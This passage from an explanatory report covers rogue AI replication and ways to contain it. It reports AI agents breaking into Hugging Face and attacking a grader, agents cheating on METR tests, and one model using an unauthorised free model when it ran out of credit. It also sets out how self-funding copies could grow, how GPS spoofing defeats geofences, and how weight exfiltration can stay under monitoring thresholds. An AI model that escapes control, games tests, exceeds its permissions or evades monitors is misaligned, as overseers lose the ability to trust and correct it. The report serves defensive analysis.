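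Newport also distrusts the written reasoning that investigators quote. Studies have found that a model's stated reasons sometimes have little to do with how it reached its answer. Models are also trained on a great deal of science fiction, and may produce lines about machine conspiracies because they fit the context. A quotation about joining a collective is therefore poor evidence that the model intended to join one.

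His description of the mechanism is accurate, and people who take the risk seriously use much the same one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also describe such a loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean only that it produces outputs we would associate with planning in a person. Their list of possible failures still includes agent populations that replicate or capture shared infrastructure.

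Newport first explained the swarm as a standard technique in which one loop hands parts of its task to other loops. Readers pointed out that these were separate agents with separate exercises and that nobody had set them up to work together, and he added a correction on 1 September. One reader also disputed the claim about drift, since the agents had pursued a few technical aims for days with considerable skill.

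Another reader defended describing the agents in terms of goals and beliefs because it helps predict what they will do. If the agents hadn't "believed" that a grader would inspect their records, they would presumably have submitted the codes and stopped. OpenAI could test this by telling a new group of agents, in a sealed copy of the environment, that nobody will read their records. If they still attacked the grader, the belief-based explanation would be wrong.

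The doubts about the agents' written reasoning weaken the table of motives more than the account of the attack, because server records and stolen files show what the agents did regardless of what they wrote. A loop can also copy files to another machine without any understanding. The Morris worm was a far simpler program, and it spread between machines without its author being able to stop it.

### METR's rogue replication model

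*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes a more demanding kind of escape, in which AI agents outside anyone's control gain money or computing power, use it to run more copies of themselves, and resist being shut down, for example by hiding their computers in many places.

The agents could grow in number without breaking into anything. Suppose each copy runs on a rented GPU at $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, and earns $60 a day from scams or freelance work:

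- Income of ten copies: 10 × $60 = $600 a day
- Rent: 10 × $36 = $360 a day
- Left over: $240 a day, enough to rent GPUs for six more copies

At $30 a day each, the same ten copies couldn't cover their rent and would start to disappear. Copies on stolen GPUs pay no rent, so their growth depends on the reproduction number instead.

PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* summarises METR's conclusion that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of rogue agents. METR nevertheless chose to concentrate on general autonomy and on how well agents adapt, which it considered more important than setting a specific test threshold for this threat.

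There are good reasons for that choice. An agent that can earn money, rent computers, fix its own faults and avoid the police can probably do many other dangerous things, so tests of general ability should detect it. An agent could also survive without causing a catastrophe. A thousand agents funded by petty fraud would be a nuisance, but they would have far less computing power than a large company or a government.

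*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* argues that people concerned with AI safety discuss this threat too little, and calls for a non-proliferation treaty. A commenter replied that researchers originally picked replication because it was concrete and easy to measure, and because it roughly tracked other dangers. The commenter argued that as people repeated the idea, they came to treat this useful proxy as a threat in its own right.

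By 2026 METR was studying rogue deployments inside AI companies, in which agents run on a company's own computers without its permission. These agents don't need to steal the weights or find GPUs, because the company already has both. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In an example Wiblin gives, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use a particular older model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It noted that the score depended only on the output, searched the internet for a free model and used that instead.

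Wiblin thinks the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment is limited computing power. An agent about to run out of credit can finish more of its task if it finds more credit, so it wouldn't need any wish to survive. Vermes writes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR expects such deployments to become considerably harder to shut down within months.

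### Replication in the companies' safety rules

AI companies publish frameworks that specify which model abilities require stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues describe how two of these frameworks stopped treating replication as one of these abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require those protections. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

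OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It moved replication from its tracked categories to its research categories, so replication can no longer hold up a release.

Anthropic's main threshold for autonomy now concerns AI research. *Autonomy Threat Models* explains that a model crosses it by replacing a whole set of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by speeding up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Such a model might well be able to replicate, but a model could learn to install itself on poorly protected servers long before it could run a research laboratory. Qwen3.6-27B installed itself on such servers in Palisade's tests, though it is far from able to do a research team's work.

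Both companies changed their rules before July 2026. The attack on Hugging Face gives them little reason to restore replication as a condition for release. OpenAI never meant to release the model that carried out most of the attack, so a rule about releases would not have applied to it. The agents also did their damage without copying any weights, so a test for replication alone could have missed the danger. For both reasons, METR's preference for measuring general autonomy looks sound.

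The incidents do weaken one reason for treating replication as a distant concern, which is that a person would have to send an agent into other people's computers. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face. Compared with METR's model, they did gain resources without permission, namely login details and other people's servers. But they didn't earn money, OpenAI had launched every one of them, and they didn't resist when it shut them down.

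Palisade's agents installed working models on servers they had broken into, but people had told them to. In no published incident has an agent done this without being told. It would probably be most likely to happen when an agent needs more computing power for its task and has already broken into a machine with a GPU. Companies can test for this by giving agents too little computing power in a sealed network and leaving an unprotected GPU server within reach. The test would be most useful before a company starts running a model internally, because the OpenAI agents got out at that stage.

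## Limits built into the machine: failsafes, fences and stop commands

OpenAI stopped its agents by shutting down the programs on its own computers. An operator who has lost contact with a drone can't do that, so engineers build in limits that should work whatever the drone's main software does. How well a limit works depends largely on whether it shares a sensor, a battery or a password with the software it restrains.

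### Runtime assurance

Engineers can't test a complicated controller, such as a neural network that steers by camera, in every situation it will meet. With runtime assurance they fly it anyway, but add a monitor that is simple enough to verify. The same steps repeat many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as continuing north at 15 metres per second.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be at the next check if it took that action.
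3. The monitor calculates whether a simple backup controller, starting from there, could still keep the aircraft within its limits.
4. If it could, the aircraft carries out the action. If not, the backup takes over at once, for instance by braking or climbing.

Checking only whether the aircraft is within its limits now would be too late. A drone flying at 15 metres per second towards a boundary one metre away is still within its limits, but it cannot stop in time.

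The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let S be the set of states (positions and speeds) within the limits, and let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft in S indefinitely. The monitor allows an action only if it leads to another state in R. Otherwise the backup takes over while the aircraft is still in R and keeps it in S. So an aircraft that starts in R never leaves S.

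This proof holds for any complex controller, including an AI model or even malware. But it assumes that the sensors report the true state, that the prediction allows for the worst wind, and that no command can reach the motors without passing the monitor.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. They wanted to try out new control software on a running system without putting it at risk. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle, because its backup flight controls used simpler rules that Boeing had already proven on the 747.

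The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a design standard for drones, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. It requires developers to show that the monitor, the switch and the backup are dependable, and then allows them to hold the complex part to a lower standard of proof. F3269 specifies how to arrange the parts, but it doesn't establish that any particular drone has them or that they work.

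A filter that only rejects bad commands offers less protection than runtime assurance, which needs a backup that takes action. The server in Ramos Silva and Burke's system rejects requests that break its safety rules, but if the drone is already flying towards a boundary, rejecting the next command won't slow it down.

### Results in flight

The best evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which has protected pilots of US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system takes over and performs the manoeuvre.

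In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the jet dived faster than the speed of sound while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The jet's automatic ground-avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Each rescue is good evidence that the system works, because the jet would almost certainly have hit the ground without it. But a count of rescues doesn't give a failure rate, and the system can't avoid an obstacle missing from its map.

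NASA engineers adapted the software for a small drone, where it ran on a mobile phone. Between late 2022 and September 2023, machine-learning programs also flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights that included mock dogfights with a piloted jet. Automatic limits constrained the programs, and safety pilots sat in the cockpit. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the pilots never had to switch the programs off during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but even if pilots had to switch a program off on one flight in 30, the chance of 21 flights without a switch-off would be about even (0.967²¹ ≈ 0.49).

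### A fence needs a stopping distance

Suppose a quadcopter flies straight at its geofence, the software boundary of its permitted area, at 15 metres per second. The monitor and the motors need half a second to react, and the drone can then brake at 5 metres per second squared:

- Distance covered during the delay: 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres
- Distance covered while braking: 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres
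- Total: 30 metres

The backup has to act at least 30 metres before the boundary. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the margin is sensitive to conditions that the designers may have treated as minor.

| Situation | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 30 m |
| The controller speeds up at 5 m/s² during the delay | 39 m |
| A tailwind raises the speed over the ground to 20 m/s | 50 m |
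| The drone flies at 30 m/s | 105 m |
| A fixed-wing drone at 15 m/s turns away in a 30-degree bank | 47 m |

The 39-metre case matters most for rogue software, because a designer who assumes that the controller will hold the drone's speed steady while the monitor reacts is trusting the program that the fence is meant to contain.

All these margins depend on a correct position. If the drone's reported position is 100 metres farther inside the fence than its true position, the backup starts when the drone seems to have 30 metres left. By then it is already 70 metres outside, and it stops 100 metres outside, a distance equal to the full position error.

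Designers can widen the margin to cover ordinary errors of a few metres, but not counterfeit satellite signals, because the attacker chooses the size of the error. The monitor could compare the satellite position with the motion that the accelerometers measure, which would expose a sudden jump. A false position that drifts by one metre per second is much harder to detect, and the error grows to 100 metres in under two minutes.

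False signals can also trigger a fence when a drone is outside the area it covers. In 2016, phones near the Kremlin began to show their location as Vnukovo airport, about 30 kilometres away. A common explanation was that the Russian authorities wanted to trigger the built-in flight restrictions of passing drones by making them calculate that they were at an airport.

On PX4 and ArduPilot, the fence runs on the flight controller, but MAVLink messages can change its boundary and its response. A compromised companion computer may therefore be able to switch the fence off before the drone crosses it. NASA's Langley Research Center designed a stronger system, Safeguard, as a separate unit with its own position sensors. It can cut the motors independently of the autopilot, so an intruder in the autopilot would have no fence settings to change.

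Cutting the motors needs a wider margin than braking, because the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. From a height of 60 metres, it falls for about 3.5 seconds. At 15 metres per second, it travels about 52 metres in that time, ignoring air resistance, and another 7.5 metres during the delay. The cut-off would have to act about 60 metres before the boundary, twice the distance braking needs.

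### Termination, watchdogs and fuel

A flight termination system deliberately ends a flight by stopping the motors, opening a parachute or, on some military test ranges, firing a small explosive charge. It needs a receiver or trigger, a power supply and a clear decision rule. The autopilot's software can fail to act on a trigger that is only a command inside the autopilot, but it cannot block a system that has its own radio, battery and wiring.

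A termination system can easily lose its independence from the autopilot if the two share even one part. Suppose the autopilot fails on one flight in 100 and the termination system independently fails to work one time in 100. Both then fail together on one flight in 10,000. If they share a battery connector that fails once in 1,000 flights, the combined rate rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the connector causes nearly all of those failures.

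On 4 July 2019 the pilot of an Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, a 95-kilogram electric drone, lost control of it during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England. The pilot used the kill switch, but it had no effect. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace that airliners use while waiting to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses.

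If a drone's kill switch fails, the drone will still stop when its battery runs out. Software can't reconfigure this limit, and operators can use it deliberately by loading only the energy a mission needs. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second with enough charge for 20 minutes can't get more than 18 kilometres away in still air. But operators also need a reserve for wind and delays, and a solar-powered aircraft may have no useful energy limit at all.

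A time limit works similarly if a separate clock enforces it. Software may be able to turn back a clock that is part of the autopilot, and false signals may be able to turn back one that takes its time from satellites.

A hardware watchdog is a timer that restarts a computer unless the software keeps resetting it. It protects against frozen programs, a common fault. On some flight-controller chips, the watchdog has its own clock and no program can stop it once it has started, though a program that can edit the start-up settings may be able to leave it off the next time. But a rogue program doesn't need to disable the watchdog, because it can keep resetting the timer while it flies the drone somewhere else.

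An independent power cut-off is a switch between the battery and the motors, controlled by a separate circuit. As long as no wire or message connects that circuit to the main software, the software can't keep the motors running once the switch opens. The cut-off needs a dependable trigger, and a faulty switch can bring down a healthy aircraft. An operator who adds one to every drone in a fleet may also be adding a common-cause failure.

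### What a stop command can and can't do

An operator can recall a drone only if it carries a receiver, and anyone who can reach that receiver can interfere with it by jamming the order to stop or sending a false one. Leaving out the receiver prevents both problems, but then nobody can recall the drone, as with the Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia.

Designers can also turn the command around, so that the drone carries on only while it keeps receiving permission.

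| Design | Effect of jamming | Effect of a forged message | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues until told to stop | Drone carries on | Forger stops the drone | Only while the link works |
| Continues only with regular permission | Drone stops | Forger keeps the drone going | Yes, by withholding permission |
| No receiver | None | None | Impossible |

A cryptographic signature with a timestamp makes forgery much harder under either radio design but doesn't prevent jamming. The choice between the designs depends on which mistake is worse. A delivery firm would rather have its drones land than fly on unsupervised, so it should require regular permission. An army expects the enemy to jam its signals, which could stop an attack if its drones needed that permission. Armies therefore have a strong reason to let drones continue without a link, or to build them without a receiver.

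Permission that expires is a compromise. Before take-off, the operator could load a signed authorisation for one area and the next 15 minutes, and a separate circuit could end the mission when the time ran out. Jamming wouldn't stop the drone early or extend its flight, but the operator couldn't intervene if a school bus entered the area in the third minute.

The stop command also has to override later commands. Otherwise an AI agent could keep countermanding the operator, as in the quarry example. A latching stop would prevent this, because the autopilot would reject all further movement commands until somebody reset it on the ground. Latching would also make a forged stop worse, since the real operator couldn't cancel it in the air.

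### Landing, returning or falling on people

After a limit trips, the aircraft still has to come down somewhere. Returning home is the best response to a lost link if everything else works, but it is a poor response to an unexplained fault. A drone two kilometres away, returning at 15 metres per second, would fly with that fault for more than two minutes over whatever lies in between.

Landing at once keeps the flight short, and descending slowly gives people below some time to move. But a slow descent requires working motors and a way to stay level. In a dense crowd, people may have nowhere to go, and the propellers are still turning when the drone reaches head height.

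Stopping the motors is the most certain way to end a flight, but also the most dangerous above people. The 725-gram Newton used in the Melbourne show, falling from 60 metres, would hit the ground with 0.725 × 9.81 × 60 ≈ 430 joules of energy, less whatever it lost to air resistance. For two categories of drone allowed over people, the FAA sets injury limits equivalent to the impact of a rigid object carrying about 15 or 34 joules. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a drone's body bends and absorbs part of the energy, but the gap is large. A parachute reduces the impact energy if the drone is high enough for the canopy to open.

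So none of the three options is good for a drone over a crowd unless it can first move aside. There is still a sensible order for the responses. If the drone's position is reliable, it can make a short flight to an empty place chosen beforehand, and if not, it can land. It would cut its motors only if it would otherwise endanger more people elsewhere. Organisers can also keep the audience out of the area where a drone could fall, which requires no software.

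### US rules for autonomous weapons

A monitor can enforce limits only on things it can measure. It can check a weapon's position, flight time and number of strikes, but it cannot measure whether a target is lawful. That limit depends on a person's decision about what to authorise.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and then let software select the target.

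The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Such a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it, unlike an aircraft under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's definition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Selecting a type of target, such as one model of tank, isn't specific enough. By that test, a drone that carries a list of object types and picks one itself is autonomous.

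The directive's closest provision to runtime assurance requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. A weapon with no receiver can't receive that input, so it can comply only by ending the attack. The directive leaves the method to the designers and doesn't specify a separate monitor or an independent cut-off.

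Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter operational use. For the second approval, the officials must verify, among other things, that trained operators can deactivate the weapon's functions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Quick reprogramming helps engineers correct a bad target classifier, but an intruder could use the same capability unless the drone accepts only signed software.

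The senior review doesn't cover supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming objects, which would include a system like Patriot when it intercepts missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles and autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so it doesn't apply to a surveillance drone that flies off or a defensive agent like Blue-17 that copies itself between military computers.

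Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts saw the 2023 revision as a clarification that imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update may have changed some of the 2023 provisions.

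The definitions are one likely place for changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and that this could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them. The distinction also matters because a project that its managers label semi-autonomous doesn't go through the senior review.

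There is little evidence about compliance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO questioned ten officials, each from a different military AI project, about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the memo's principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

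The memo is separate from Directive 3000.09, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common the problem is. But the directive makes monitoring a condition for fielding the weapons it reviews, so it is a bad sign if project officials don't know whether monitoring will happen. KJZZ also reports that the office responsible for teaching these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

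### A Swedish drone and its search area

A Swedish demonstration illustrates how people can authorise an area rather than a target. On 21 September, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone had chosen and bombed a target on its own, but had relied on a map drawn by people. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the AI, and BAE Systems Bofors supplied the loitering munition.

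Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the drone's mission. After somebody pressed a button to start the system, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication. A designated pilot stood by to take over.

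People had set the mission's parameters to engage an armoured engineering vehicle, so the software determined only which object in view fitted that description. The weapon would still be autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because the operator had selected a type of target rather than a particular vehicle or group.

Confining a drone to an area drawn by a human limits the damage that a bad classifier can do. Suppose an area of one square kilometre contains 20 civilian vehicles and the software mistakes one in 100 for a military target. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent. An area of 25 square kilometres with the same traffic density would contain 500 vehicles, and the chance would be over 99 per cent. Ranking the possible targets helps if a real one is present and scores higher than the misidentified vehicles. If the real target has left, the drone may attack the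 civilian vehicle with the highest score.

False satellite signals can also shift the area, as they can any geofence, if the drone relies on them to locate the boundary. The standby pilot could catch that error only over a working link, and the system is designed to operate without one. In combat, jamming could leave the map and the classifier as the only limits.

One successful mission is weak evidence of reliability. Software that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on its only attempt. To be 95 per cent confident that a system works at least 99 per cent of the time, testers would need about 300 missions in a row without a failure, and those missions would have to include civilian vehicles, bad weather and attempts at deception.

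Scaleout's own figures mostly concern speed. The company describes a drone tested at Karlskoga, Sweden, at −18 °C over snow, with a range of five kilometres and a fixed list of target types that includes missile launchers and command vehicles. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate demonstration. It reports that the software in that demonstration processed 30 images a second while the drone flew at about 20 metres per second, so the drone moved roughly 70 centimetres between images. That is fast enough for steering, but it doesn't measure how often the software picks the right object.

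The project received €100,000 from a NATO technology programme. NATO has not ordered the weapon.

### Civil rules in 2026

Civil regulators rely more on warnings and identification than on stopping a drone by force. The clearest change in 2026 was in the United Kingdom. Since 1 January, drones in most of the new product classes there have had to use Remote ID, a radio broadcast of the drone's identity and position. Most other camera drones weighing 100 grams or more will have to start using it in 2028.

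The United States has enforced a similar rule since March 2024. A new drone with built-in Remote ID has to test the broadcast when it starts up and must not take off if the test fails. The system helps police find the operator of a stray drone, but doesn't bring the drone down. Someone who builds a drone for an attack can leave Remote ID out.

Neither the European Union nor the United States makes a geofence compulsory for every drone. In the European Union, the common classes need a "geo-awareness" function, which has to warn the pilot about restricted airspace but doesn't have to stop the aircraft. DJI used to block many flights near sensitive sites, but in January 2025 it replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

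The EU requires drones in the common classes above the very lightest to have a reliable and predictable way to regain a lost control link or end the flight with less risk to other people. The US rules for small drones instead require the pilot to make sure that the aircraft poses no undue hazard if control fails for any reason. In August 2025 the FAA proposed further rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, where nobody may be close enough to see a failsafe go wrong.

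The strictest civil requirement applies to an EU class called C6, which covers drones for certain flights beyond the pilot's sight. A C6 drone must be able to keep itself inside a programmed volume of airspace, or geofence. It must also give the pilot a way to end the flight that is independent of both the autopilot and the geofence, and that forces the drone down without letting it travel any farther under power. As written, this requirement would have covered the failure at Goodwood. To find out whether a given drone's cut-off is independent, inspectors have to disable the autopilot and press the button.

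## Keeping software on the machines it was meant for

A kill switch can bring down one drone, but it can't stop a program that has already copied itself to another. Engineers try to prevent the copying by putting barriers at each step a program must take to spread to a new machine. For example, a worm that has infected a delivery drone in a hangar would have to connect to the drone in the next dock, install itself, start running, and then pass as a normal member of the fleet.

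### Getting a connection

If every drone has its own key, a drone can check which machine is contacting it. It sends the other machine a random number, the other machine signs the number with a private key stored in a chip, and the drone checks the signature against a certificate from the fleet's owner. The number changes each time, so a recording of an earlier exchange won't pass the check.

An intruder who extracts one drone's key can impersonate only that drone, and the owner can cancel the key without affecting the other drones. But the key identifies the machine, not the software running on it. A worm that infects the drone can use the key without extracting it if it can get the drone's chip to sign messages on its behalf.

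A new machine gets its first key from its owner through pairing. In one of the stronger forms of Bluetooth pairing, both devices display a six-digit number and a person confirms that they match, so an intruder between them has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. A robot without a screen can't do this, and many such devices pair with anyone nearby as a result. Their makers could instead require a printed code or a button press, and have the robot refuse pairing after set-up. These measures would probably have kept out strangers using UniPwn, but not malware on the owner's phone.

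### Installing and starting

Signed firmware can stop a worm that connects to a drone and tries to install itself as an update. The maker runs each release through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The maker then signs that number with a private key. The drone, which holds only the matching public key, recomputes the number from the file it received and rejects the file if the signature doesn't match. An attacker who extracts the public key from a captured drone can't sign firmware with it, though this was possible with the shared key in the Philips lamps.

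A worm can avoid this check by exploiting a flaw in a program that is already running, which lets it work in memory without using the updater. Scripts, which often make up an AI agent's harness, can also get past the check. The companion computer may already have a properly signed interpreter, which will run the worm's scripts as well as the owner's unless the owner restricts scripts too.

Secure boot repeats the signature check every time the machine starts. Permanent code in the chip checks the bootloader, which checks the operating system, and so on. A worm that has altered any of these files won't survive a restart. Restarting also removes a worm that exists only in memory, even without secure boot, but the worm can return through the same flaw a minute later.

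An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. BlackLotus, Windows malware that researchers described in 2023, got past secure boot by installing an old Microsoft boot program. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, but computers still accepted the old version. A drone can block this attack by storing the lowest version number it will accept, but if a new release is faulty, its owner then can't go back to an earlier one.

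Many drones don't enforce software signatures. ArduPilot enforces them only if the owner installs a special bootloader, and Nvidia's Jetson modules do so only if the drone's maker burns its own key into the chip.

### Proving what is running

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to another machine which software it started with. During start-up, a security chip keeps a running value and updates it for each program before that program runs:

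- New value = hash(old value, hash of the program)

Software can't reset the chip's running value without restarting the machine, so a program that starts later can't erase its own record. The fleet's server sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the running value, and the server compares that value with those of approved releases. An infected drone can't just report an approved value, because the chip signs only what it recorded.

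But the chip only records which software started, so its recorded value doesn't change if a worm later enters an approved program through a flaw. Some systems therefore also check memory at intervals. ElSawy, Kishk and Alouini (2020) point out in *Spatial Firewalls* that scheduled checks have to remove infections faster than the malware spreads, and that a device infected just after one check stays infected until the next.

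Suppose each drone infected with a worm infects another every six hours, and every check finds and removes the worm. With daily checks, an infection lasts 12 hours on average, so the reproduction number R is 12 ÷ 6 = 2 and the worm spreads. With checks every eight hours, an infection lasts four hours on average, so R is 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67 and the worm dies out. However, these checks interrupt healthy drones three times as often.

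A fleet can also monitor how its drones behave. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, note that a drone compromised after joining a swarm has already passed its identity check. They propose mixing small test tasks, such as a quick flight to a given point, into the real work, and using how late and how inaccurately a drone arrives to update the estimated chance that it is malicious.

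For instance, suppose a fifth of the drones are malicious, and malicious drones fail half the tests while honest ones fail a tenth. After one failure, the chance that a drone is malicious rises from 20 per cent to 56 per cent, and after two to 86 per cent. This method depends on malicious drones flying worse than honest ones. Wang and colleagues assume they do because they save energy for a later attack, but a worm that didn't change how a drone flies could pass every test.

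### Binding a program to approved hardware

An owner can also encrypt a program or a model's weights with a key that a chip releases only if the machine is approved and started with approved software. Someone who copies the file elsewhere can't decrypt it.

This encryption keeps the owner's program on approved machines, but it doesn't keep other programs out. A worm carries its own unencrypted files, and only signature checks or a list of permitted programs can stop it from starting. The owner's program also has to be readable in memory while it runs, so an intruder with full control of an approved machine may be able to copy it.

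The NATO workshop's mobile defensive agents would need both kinds of protection, because an agent should be able to start on any authorised device and nowhere else. If its code were encrypted for those devices, a copy that reached any other computer couldn't start, so security wouldn't depend on the agent deleting itself.

### Bad updates through a trusted channel

All these checks accept whatever the holder of the signing key approves. In 2023 criminals leaked private keys they had stolen from the computer maker MSI, including some for signing start-up code. The chips permanently store the matching public keys, so MSI couldn't simply send out replacements.

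Attackers can sometimes get past signature checks without the signing key. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had added a backdoor to SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, which passed their signature checks because the signature was valid.

An honest mistake can spread the same way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. If an update crashes a drone's flight software in the air, the drone may fall and be damaged beyond repair.

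Research on drone updates tends to focus on speed. *SwarmUpdate* (Geng, Givigi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for updating swarms far from any base. One "updater" drone passes the software to the leader of each group, and each leader passes it to its followers. In simulation, the swarm finished updating up to 78.3 per cent sooner than with an auction-based method and up to 47.7 per cent sooner than when drones rebroadcast the software to each other. If each drone can update ten others at a time, the method reaches 100 drones in two rounds and 1,000 in three.

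A bad update would spread as fast as a good one. In the published procedure, a follower confirms each packet, applies the patch when all the packets have arrived, and reports back. The confirmations show that the file is complete, but none of the listed steps checks who made it, so a fleet's operators would have to add that check.

That check has to cover model files as well as programs, because someone who altered a model file could change what a drone recognises without changing its program. Geng and colleagues also send partial updates to the drones' image-recognition models, and cut the size of these updates by 73.3 per cent by changing only one of eight layers.

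Fleet owners can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few drones first. If a fault appears in 5 per cent of drones, a trial on ten has a 40 per cent chance of revealing it, while a trial on 60 has a 95 per cent chance. But a trial can miss malicious code that is inactive at first. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, longer than many trials last. Requiring two people with separate keys to approve each release helps against a stolen key, but they would still have approved the SolarWinds update unless they had compared the finished program with its source code.

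The risk extends to the makers' suppliers. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, malware in a widely used open-source package got onto two computers at OpenAI. The company found no evidence that the intruders had reached customer data or production systems. It still changed its certificates and gave users of its Mac apps a deadline to update them, in case anyone tried to pass off other software as OpenAI's.

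### Segmentation and outgoing traffic

If a worm does start on one machine, segmentation can still keep it from reaching the rest by splitting the network into parts and controlling traffic between them. Guan and colleagues recommend segmentation and call the undivided network used to test the Toronto worm the worst case.

Suppose an owner divides 1,000 machines into 20 segments of 50, and a worm takes over every machine in any segment it enters. If each infected machine has a 1 per cent chance of infecting another segment, each infected segment infects 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 others on average. The outbreak then stops after an average of two segments, or 100 machines. At 3 per cent, each segment infects an average of 1.5 others, and the worm can spread through the whole network.

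Shared services undermine segmentation because every segment needs them. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a software package store that had it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) traces the whole escalation to that one shared store, which had broader access than it needed. In a drone fleet, the update server and the charging docks may connect every segment in the same way.

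An owner can block all outgoing traffic except to a list of permitted destinations, instead of blocking only forbidden ones, as is usual. This suits drones, which may need only a control server, an update server and a weather service. A worm couldn't then download a model from a public site or send out the data it collects, unless it could use one of the permitted servers as a relay.

The block also has to be switched on. When Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests, a misconfiguration had given the test machines internet access. Anthropic says that neither it nor its testing partner knew about this, and that checking every access path beforehand would have helped.

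Short-lived credentials limit what an intruder can do with a stolen login. If a password expires after an hour instead of a year, later copies of a worm soon have to steal a new one. The Cloud Security Alliance also advises monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, because fetching a package, saving a file and requesting a login may each look normal even when together they amount to a break-in.

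Model weights are large enough that network monitoring could, in principle, detect their transfer. But if an alarm sounds only when a machine sends out more than 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder could send 9 gigabytes a day and remove a 119-gigabyte model in two weeks. With ten infected machines, it would take less than two days. A limit on the total leaving the building is therefore more useful than a limit per machine. Neither limit stops an agent that runs on an open-weight model from having the next machine download the weights from a public site, which is another reason to block network traffic by default.

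### Quarantine by a few protected devices

Cheap wireless devices often can't run security software. ElSawy and colleagues asked how many devices would need it if each protected device, or "spatial firewall", could also protect its neighbours. Neighbours within range must check with the firewall before they run or pass on any code they receive by radio.

The team simulated an area of four by four kilometres with about 1,280 randomly placed devices, each with a range of 200 metres. An outbreak was possible if the unprotected devices formed a connected cluster that spanned the area. When firewalls were placed on randomly chosen devices, 9 per cent of the devices needed one to break up the cluster. Choosing the devices with the most neighbours worked less well than choosing at random, because these devices tend to be close together and protect the same area. Choosing well-connected devices that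 were also a minimum distance apart reduced the share needed to 6 per cent.

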